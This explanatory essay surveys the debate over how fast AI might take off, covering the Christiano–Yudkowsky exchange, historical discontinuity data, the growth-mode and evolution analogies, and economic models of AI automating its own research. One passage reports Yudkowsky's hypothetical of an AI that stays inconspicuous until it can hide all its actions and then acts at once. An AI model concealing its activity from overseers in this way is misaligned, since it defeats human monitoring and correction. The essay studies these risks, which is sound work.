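Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone usually builds the worse version first. He expected a slightly less intelligent AI to come before an incredibly intelligent one and to be powerful enough to transform the economy and warfare, so the world would already be changing very fast by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrived.

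The argument relies on competition. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. If many investors are looking for such opportunities, they are unlikely to miss a large one.

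Christiano expected a gradual takeoff that would still be quick by ordinary standards, lasting only a few years. He later gave about a 30 per cent chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in a single year without first doubling over four years.

The argument works only if a slightly less capable AI is nearly as useful as a more capable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a much faster takeoff, disputed this in a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and now had 10 per cent of its market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

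Yudkowsky's example for AI was concealment. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would expect to be caught and so would do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide everything might act at once. A small improvement in ability would then completely change the AI's behaviour, with no warning signs in how the weaker system behaved.

For the rule about crowded fields to apply, AI must also be a crowded field, and whether it is depends on where we draw the field's boundary. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on aeroplanes, but many were working on balloons and airships. If a small team made a sudden breakthrough in AI, someone could defend the rule afterwards by saying that few people had been working on that team's method.

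Christiano answers that a new technology normally starts out worse than the one it will replace. In an important field, people notice it and invest in it before it catches up, so observers can see the change coming. His view would therefore be less plausible if a little-known method overtook the best-funded AI systems before outsiders had seen it improve.

### How often do technologies jump?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could carry electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new material raised the record by almost 60 degrees, which would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate.

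AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it equals at least 100 years of progress, and *robust* if it clearly departs from the earlier trend. These are some of the results that AI Impacts (2015) lists on a page last updated in 2021:

| Event | What improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
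| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| New superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Playing strength | No jump above 10 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled correctly | No jump above 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Twelve of the trends (32 per cent) had at least one such jump. Grace considered this share an upper limit at best on how common jumps like these are, because the researchers had chosen trends they thought might contain jumps. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

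Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern, because people compete hardest to improve what they care about most. AI developers care most about general ability, so progress in it should be fairly smooth. However, six trends are too few to settle the matter. Even if 39 per cent of all such trends contained a large jump, there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in six.

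Gradual improvement in one respect can also cause a sudden jump in another. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, similar to that of a fast ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gradually got faster, and by the time one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

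Someone who understood the threshold could sometimes have predicted the jump. Grace points out that a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to travel between continents, because it is unpowered for most of its flight. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic would jump once rockets had the range.

AI could cross a similar threshold in jobs with many steps. If a system gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it has almost no chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. People who only checked whether the system could do the whole job might see a sudden change that they would have expected if they had measured its error rate.

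The size of a jump also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the trend is steady exponential growth in the size of British warships. But their growth had been accelerating, and on a curve that includes the acceleration, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

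A lasting change in the rate of progress would matter more for takeoff than a single jump. Grace found that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 degrees per year after the 1987 discovery. She cautioned that this pattern was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, we should expect faster progress after a large jump in AI.

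### Hanson's growth modes

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divided the growth of the whole economy over human history into three periods, or *growth modes*, each with its own typical rate. The human population or economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

Economic growth became nearly 300 times faster with farming and then another 60 times faster with industry. Hanson suggested that machines able to replace human workers could speed up growth again. If they did so by a similar factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

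The change could also begin abruptly. Industry transformed growth over perhaps one or two centuries, much less than the 900 years a farming economy took to double. If the next change took the same fraction of the industrial economy's 15-year doubling time, it would last two or three years. That would probably count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, because the economy would have little time to double over four years before it doubled in one.

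People usually place Hanson on the gradual side of the debate because he expected growth to speed up across the whole economy. He thought many companies would develop different parts of the technology and trade with each other, so no single project would be likely to leave everyone else behind. The historical record he uses supports only part of this view, because it gives some reason to expect the gains to spread but also some reason to expect a dramatic change of pace.

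Hanson's analogy holds only if AI would transform growth as farming and industry did, and by a similar amount. Two earlier transitions are a very small sample, and estimates of growth before farming are particularly uncertain. The record also doesn't show why each change was as large as it was, so it gives little basis for judging whether the next would be ten times larger or smaller.

### Small changes in the brain

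The most common analogy for a fast takeoff is the evolution of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago and still have similar brains. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but they have far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world.

Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet the same kind of brain can also do nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Yudkowsky therefore inferred that a fairly small change to a mind can sometimes give it a huge range of new abilities. If AI researchers found a similar change, AI might become extremely capable without first spending years at an intermediate level.

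Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up a culture. A trait can change very quickly once evolution starts to favour it, especially if simple improvements were already available. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find many of the simple improvements early.

In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, Christiano also noted that evolution acts mainly on individuals. A group benefits greatly when its members pass on their knowledge, but an individual who teaches the next generation may gain very little. Evolution might therefore have missed improvements that would have been extremely valuable to the group.

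Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence. Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance, because it did not show that AI would develop smoothly. Human evolution still shows that a limited change in design can produce an enormous gain in general ability.

That seems right, but AI developers might first discover several less general systems that are still useful enough to transform the economy, which is what Christiano expected. Evolution can show that a sudden gain is possible, but not that one is likely when people are searching for gradual improvements.

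*Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that Christiano's reply holds only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture and people are good at finding comparable improvements to AI. The essay gives these two claims rough probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, which would put the chance that the reply is right at no more than 30 per cent.

One reason for doubt is that culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average. At 95 per cent it lasts 20, and at 99 per cent it lasts 100. Small improvements in memory or teaching could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group builds up, even if evolution had favoured culture from the beginning.

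AI developers may also overlook simple improvements. According to the essay, the field dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave much of the detailed design to a training process they don't fully understand. If they train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, those abilities might appear suddenly, as they did in human evolution.

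Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raises a different objection, that human evolution is a very bad reference class for AI. Evolution slowly changes the genes that shape how animals learn, but each animal starts learning from scratch, and most of its knowledge is lost when it dies. Culture made a sudden difference because it let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Developers don't train AI in a way that repeatedly loses most of what was learned.

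If Pope is right about why humans advanced so quickly, we should not expect AI to get the same gain from culture, because language models already learn from a large amount of human writing. But a different change, such as AI taking over its own development, could still have a large effect.

### The reactor's threshold

Yudkowsky's other main analogy is the nuclear chain reaction. Christiano wrote that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that the first reactor also had a slightly worse predecessor, which was the same pile an hour earlier.

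Christiano also expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the reactor's multiplication factor. A tiny change in the pile that raises the factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. For AI to behave similarly, each improvement would have to make further improvements possible, and the process would have to go from fading out to sustaining itself.

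Christiano agreed that AI could speed up its own development, but he expected people to contribute for much of the process. Human researchers would already be improving AI, and AI would gradually add to their work. It would overtake them when it was improving AI about as fast as they were. He saw no reason to expect AI to contribute little and then suddenly become able to double its abilities in ten seconds.

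Christiano imagined AI first doubling the whole field's rate of progress. The rate might double again after six months, and then again after three. Progress could therefore become extremely fast even in his version, but people would already have seen AI make a large difference to research. How strong this feedback is likely to be depends on the details of AI research, which we cannot learn from the reactor.

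The first reactor also shows that crossing a threshold need not cause an immediate explosion. Fermi's pile took about a minute to double its output because some neutrons were released late. AI research could have similar delays if experiments take weeks or companies have to wait for new computers. If those delays were short, growth could be much faster.

Fermi's team could predict when the pile would cross the threshold because they knew what to measure. AI researchers have no equally reliable measurement of how close AI is to sustaining its own improvement. The analogy gives a good reason not to assume that a small change will have a small effect, but it doesn't show whether AI is near a threshold or what would happen if AI crossed one.

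### Who chooses the comparison?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson preferred ideas that economists had already tested on many cases, such as how innovations spread and why companies trade. Yudkowsky argued that those cases all came from a world where human brains did the inventing, so they might be a poor guide to machines that could redesign their own minds.

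More examples could not easily settle their disagreement, because each gave reasons why the other's cases were different, a pattern called "reference class tennis."

Much the same thing happened in 2021, when Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, then dismissed human evolution and other counterexamples one at a time. Yudkowsky asked what readers would think of an essay that treated fast takeoff as the default and rejected every argument for a slow one in the same way.

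The complaint is fair, since a default needs evidence too, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's examples. He mentioned Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. People remember these partly because they were large advances, so they are weak evidence of how often progress is sudden. AI Impacts at least also counted trends without jumps, although it did not choose its trends at random.

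Yudkowsky also said that AI progress between 2015 and 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than Yudkowsky himself had predicted. He had in mind systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and GPT-3, a language model that could do many different tasks. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how far the game-playing systems had departed from earlier trends. He expected that the switch from single programmers to a large, well-funded team would explain much of the improvement in Go.

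This kind of disagreement is common in debates about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82 per cent as contradictory. The two sides mostly disagreed about causes and about what would happen, and rarely about current facts.

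Koçak and colleagues studied existential risk more broadly, but the same is true of most of the analogies here. Christiano and Yudkowsky both know that humans changed the world much more than chimpanzees did. They disagree about why, and so about whether AI is likely to follow the same pattern. More facts about chimpanzees would help only if they helped explain that difference.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

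Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and eventually gave forecasts on whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16 per cent, and Christiano at less than 8 per cent.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had therefore made the better forecast, although he too had thought the outcome unlikely.

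If we take their probabilities as exactly 16 and 8 per cent, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that the other forecaster did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should, after the result, have given Yudkowsky's forecast a weight of two thirds. But both forecasts were about mathematics, so this doesn't show that a fast takeoff is twice as likely as a slow one.

To learn about takeoff from the gold medal, we would need to know how likely it was under a gradual takeoff and under a sudden one. Someone who expected rapid but steady progress in mathematics could have given it an 80 per cent chance. The result mainly suggests that both men underestimated how quickly AI would improve at competition mathematics.

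The gold medal was not especially sudden either. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one point short of gold. Human researchers developed the systems in both years, so the result is very weak evidence about how fast AI would progress if it did most of the research itself.

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano also predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would considerably speed up programming long before the most dramatic changes. Coding assistants have since become much more useful without an obvious takeoff. But Yudkowsky also expected more primitive systems to come first, so this is only weak evidence against his view.

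### A smooth index and a jumping benchmark

Whether recent AI progress looks gradual depends on how we measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Results on a single test can look very different. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in small, game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. Humans can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent. By early September, the best score was 62.7 per cent.

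The 62.7 per cent score is from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used additional features from its developer. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher one may better reflect what people can do with the model.

The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent looks abrupt partly because the test was so difficult at first. A system's score can rise quickly as its ability nears the level a test requires, even if that ability is improving steadily. The score has to level off once the system can do nearly everything on the test.

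We can see the effect by dividing the points scored by the points missed. The best ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.2 per cent in late July, so the three results are:

| Date in 2026 | Score | Points scored ÷ points missed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Late July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| Early September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The score rose by about 30 percentage points in the first four months and another 32 in the next six weeks, while the ratio in the last column roughly tripled each month in both periods. The same progress can therefore appear to accelerate sharply on one scale and hold steady on another, though three results from different models are not enough to establish a trend.

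An index can also hide a sudden change. If an index is a simple average of 40 tests, and AI goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one of them while the others stay the same, the index rises by only 2.5 points. If that test measures AI research ability, this small rise could matter much more than a large improvement on all the others.

Epoch's index is more complicated than a simple average, but combining tests still tends to smooth out jumps in the scores on individual tests. Epoch also found that the best score on the index had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The steady rise since then doesn't rule out another acceleration like that.

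Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much AI improves when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky said the first measurement would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. More generally, he doubted that anyone knew what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of "real" AI progress.

The right measure may depend on what we want to know. To tell when AI will replace people in a particular job, we should measure whether it can do the whole job, though its error rate on the separate steps may be more useful for predicting that moment in advance. For takeoff, the most relevant measure is how much AI speeds up further progress, which standard tests don't capture directly.

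### A record made mostly by people

Even a perfect measure of past progress might be a poor guide to takeoff. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. Progress had followed smooth curves as developers used more computing power and data, and humans had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

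This is reasonable evidence that AI had not started a takeoff by late 2025, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI started to make the major advances. Before the first reactor reached critical size, an observer could also have reported that no chain reaction had ever sustained itself.

Another problem with El Louadi's graph of smooth progress is that he calculated its main line from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes smooth improvement, not from measured test results. The line would therefore have looked smooth even if AI's test results had jumped.

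He also noted that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research had grown nearly fivefold. But the best models were already getting about 90 per cent of the questions right, so there was little room for improvement. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading tests often reach this stage within two years of release. Shrinking yearly gains may therefore reflect the limits of the test more than slower progress in AI.

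The records that support a gradual takeoff have a similar limitation, because AI Impacts' trends and Hanson's growth modes both come from periods when humans did the research. New researchers take decades to train and can't work much faster than earlier ones did. If AI could do the same work, a company could add researchers as quickly as it could get computers to run them. Progress might then become much faster even if the research stayed just as difficult.

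Replacing human researchers with AI would not necessarily remove every delay. Experiments could still take a long time, and new ideas might become harder to find. Past research faced these obstacles too, so its pace is still some evidence about the speed of takeoff. It is hard to know how much of that pace came from the limits of human researchers and how much from limits that AI would also face.

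The analogies for a fast takeoff do not solve this problem. No researchers were improving human brains during evolution, and people designed the reactor that followed Fermi's pile. These examples show that a small change can have a large effect, but not what happens when a technology gradually takes over the work of improving itself.

Watching AI do more of AI research could provide direct evidence about the speed of takeoff. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, people who expect human-level AI to be a long way off should reconsider their assumptions. If progress continued at the same pace while that share rose, it would be evidence that human researchers had not been the main limit. If progress sped up, past trends would become a worse guide to future progress.

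## What do models of AI improving AI add?

The analogies left open how fast AI would improve if it did most of the research itself. Economists and AI researchers have tried to answer this with equations for the feedback loop. The equations show which quantities determine whether the loop speeds up or dies away, and researchers can estimate some of those quantities from today's AI industry. So far, some estimates imply that the loop would speed up and others that it would die away.

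The idea of AI improving AI goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

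Good gave a reason to expect a loop in which machines design better machines, but he did not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress would slow down even though each machine could design a better one.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research makes an economy more productive. For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the number of researchers. Then

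progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41 per cent, because some of them do the same things. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

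growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β.

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage rate at which software efficiency improves halves each time efficiency doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A, where C is a fixed amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

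growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, which is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When the returns are above one, each improvement adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away, so the growth rate rises. The growth rate falls when the returns are below one.

If the acceleration sustains itself while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*. Fixing the hardware makes this a demanding test, because companies would probably keep buying computers.

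### From returns to doubling times

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers.

If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the third takes four and a half papers, four researchers finish in just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down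 if it needs more.

In general, if the returns are r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it. If we ignore duplicated work, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Returns to research effort | Length of the first five doublings (days) | Days until ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
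|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 1,605 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 188 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | 80 |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into 81 days. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, but they do not know how far above human ability those limits lie.

Whether returns are above or below 1 matters less over a short period than over a long one. Ten doublings take 384 days with returns of 0.93 and 247 days with returns of 1.07. Only the second case is an explosion, but both would transform AI in about a year. Even with returns of 0.7, the software would become about 30 times more efficient within a year. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if the loop eventually fades.

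The symbol r means different things in different papers. Eth and Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent in the equation "progress per year = k × A^r", which equals 1 + λ − β. Both have a threshold of one, so they are easy to confuse. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, Eth and Davidson's r is 3 and Ord's is 1.2.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns before AI does any research by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of planning problem), and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data.

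These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools, and progress in teaching models to do entirely new things. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might raise the returns by up to a factor of two, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because rapidly growing computing power had helped past researchers, and an explosion on fixed hardware would lack that help.

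Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. They also expected the pace to jump as soon as AI took over, to between 2 and 32 times that of 2020 to 2024. Their median was 8 times, at which a year's progress would take six and a half weeks.

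The adjustments are larger than the estimate's distance from the threshold. Doubling 1.4 twice gives 5.6, while halving it once gives 0.7. Nobody has measured any of these factors well. The estimates support taking an explosion seriously, but the 60 per cent figure depends heavily on judgement.

The measurements behind these models are also weak. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made some of the estimates themselves, list the problems in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). One of their measures of research effort on language models counted the papers published in that field. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as a technique for connecting the layers of a network that came from image recognition. A count of language papers misses that work, and nobody knows how much of it to include.

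### Can clever software replace computers?

Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. A million AI researchers with no more computers than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill estimated how much this matters from OpenAI's spending since late 2022. Computing power took roughly two thirds of the money spent on research, and staff took the rest. In a competitive market, each input's share of spending should match its contribution to the output, which suggests the formula

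research output = (computing power)^(2/3) × (researchers)^(1/3).

With computing power fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 26 per cent. This means dividing every estimate of the returns by three, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. At that value, progress slows down instead of accelerating. If experiments were so essential that no number of researchers could make up for a shortage of computers, even very high returns would not sustain an explosion.

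Eth and Davidson replied that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They added that researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

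They also gave a reason to expect the opposite. As computing power grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easiest improvements. On fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching among methods that others had already explored.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, which economists express as an *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Above one, plenty of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and about zero when they counted only experiments as large as the leading models of the time. Data from the same industry can therefore suggest either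 that computing power hardly limits an intelligence explosion or that it prevents one. Which is right depends on whether small experiments are enough to improve the largest models, and these data do not settle that.

### How the equation settled the answer

Jones's equation makes progress depend on A raised to some power, a form economists choose because it is simple and flexible. Ord noticed that this form leaves out a class of outcomes.

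If progress per year is k × A^r, with r in Ord's sense, then r = 1 gives exponential growth, like a bank balance at a fixed interest rate. Any r above 1, even 1.001, gives a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The equation allows nothing in between, so anyone who uses it and finds faster-than-exponential growth has to conclude that the curve reaches infinity, whatever the data are like.

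Other equations allow more. Suppose progress per year is some function f(A). Each small step upwards takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

∫ dA / f(A),

which adds up these times over every level from the start. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is exactly one year. But if f(A) is A × ln A, the total is infinite, so no date exists by which A becomes infinite. The growth is still enormous. Starting from 2.7, A reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential.

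Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others shared more ideas. Ord thought this possibility would have been a minor point if loops worked continuously, but in practice each pass around the loop takes time.

### Generation time

The *generation time* is how long AI takes to make an improvement that helps with the next one. Jones's equation has no such delay, because every improvement immediately speeds up research.

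Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that shows why the delay matters. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but the sixth and every later one would take a month. After four years, computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. Their speed would then grow exponentially, doubling every month and increasing by a factor of about 4,000 per year.

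Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The improvements must add up to an unlimited total, and the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 2. Shrinking towards zero is not enough, since times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no limit to their total. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date, however quickly the improvements grow.

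This differs from looking at doubling times, as in the earlier table. If every pass takes a month and the passes multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, and so on, the average doubling time keeps falling towards zero. Growth is faster than exponential, but A is still finite after any number of months.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to make chips takes decades, and training a large model takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so he expects those gains to run out quickly. Eth and Davidson had suggested that training could keep getting shorter. If software became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with ten times as much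 effective computing power. That would speed up the loop for a while, but the loop would keep accelerating only with a long series of such gains.

Ord considers it plausible that progress would first be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortened the loop, then settle into much faster exponential growth once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

Takeoff could still be fast, and progress doesn't have to become infinite to be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. His argument removes a reason to expect an explosion without limit, but we still need evidence to estimate the length of the shortest loop.

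### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Another weakness of the standard equation is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant scientist, and that enough copies of an old language model could replace a new one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, considered this implausible and separated two kinds of progress: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

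Neither making AI cheaper to run nor extending it to more tasks is enough alone. Suppose AI becomes almost free to run but can do only 90 per cent of the tasks. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research speeds up by a factor of ten at most. Tadepalli's central assumption is that tasks can partly replace each other, which raises the limit to about 370. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the same computers have to do more of the work and there are no new researchers.

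His model therefore has two returns, and both must exceed one for an explosion. To estimate the efficiency returns, he divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at the leading companies. Efficiency had risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gave returns of 1.07 (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52).

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli started from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then estimated how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling of the horizon would automate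 about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could still do. This gave capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included every task above one hour, the same method implied about 30 per cent. With his other central inputs, the capability returns would be about 1.4, still above the threshold, but by much less.

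Ord argues that a model which never made a mistake on tasks like METR's would have an infinite time horizon, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The horizon could therefore rise very quickly while some research tasks remained out of reach.

### What the 49 per cent means

Tadepalli's estimates depend on six uncertain inputs. He drew a random value for each from a range based on published evidence, calculated both returns, and repeated this 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7 per cent, only efficiency improved fast enough, and in the remaining 7 per cent, neither did.

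The median capability return in the simulation was 2.01, well below the 3.45 he got from the central inputs, because the ranges for some inputs extend much further in one direction than the other. When he took the smaller of the two returns in each draw, the median was 0.99, very close to the threshold.

Tadepalli's 49 per cent is how often an explosion occurs if his model is right and its inputs follow the distributions he assumed. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Like the risk given in a collider safety report, it leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. His model also omits the computing power that experiments use, which Ho and Whitfill thought might prevent an explosion, and AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research, which might cause one. He kept the power-law form of Jones's equation, so growth that keeps accelerating in his model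 always reaches infinity at a fixed date, an objection Ord had already raised.

The inputs matter as much as the model. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four measurements by other researchers. Dividing each by the growth in staff shows what it would imply if it were the only one:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
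| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Software gains that do not depend on the scale of the system | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

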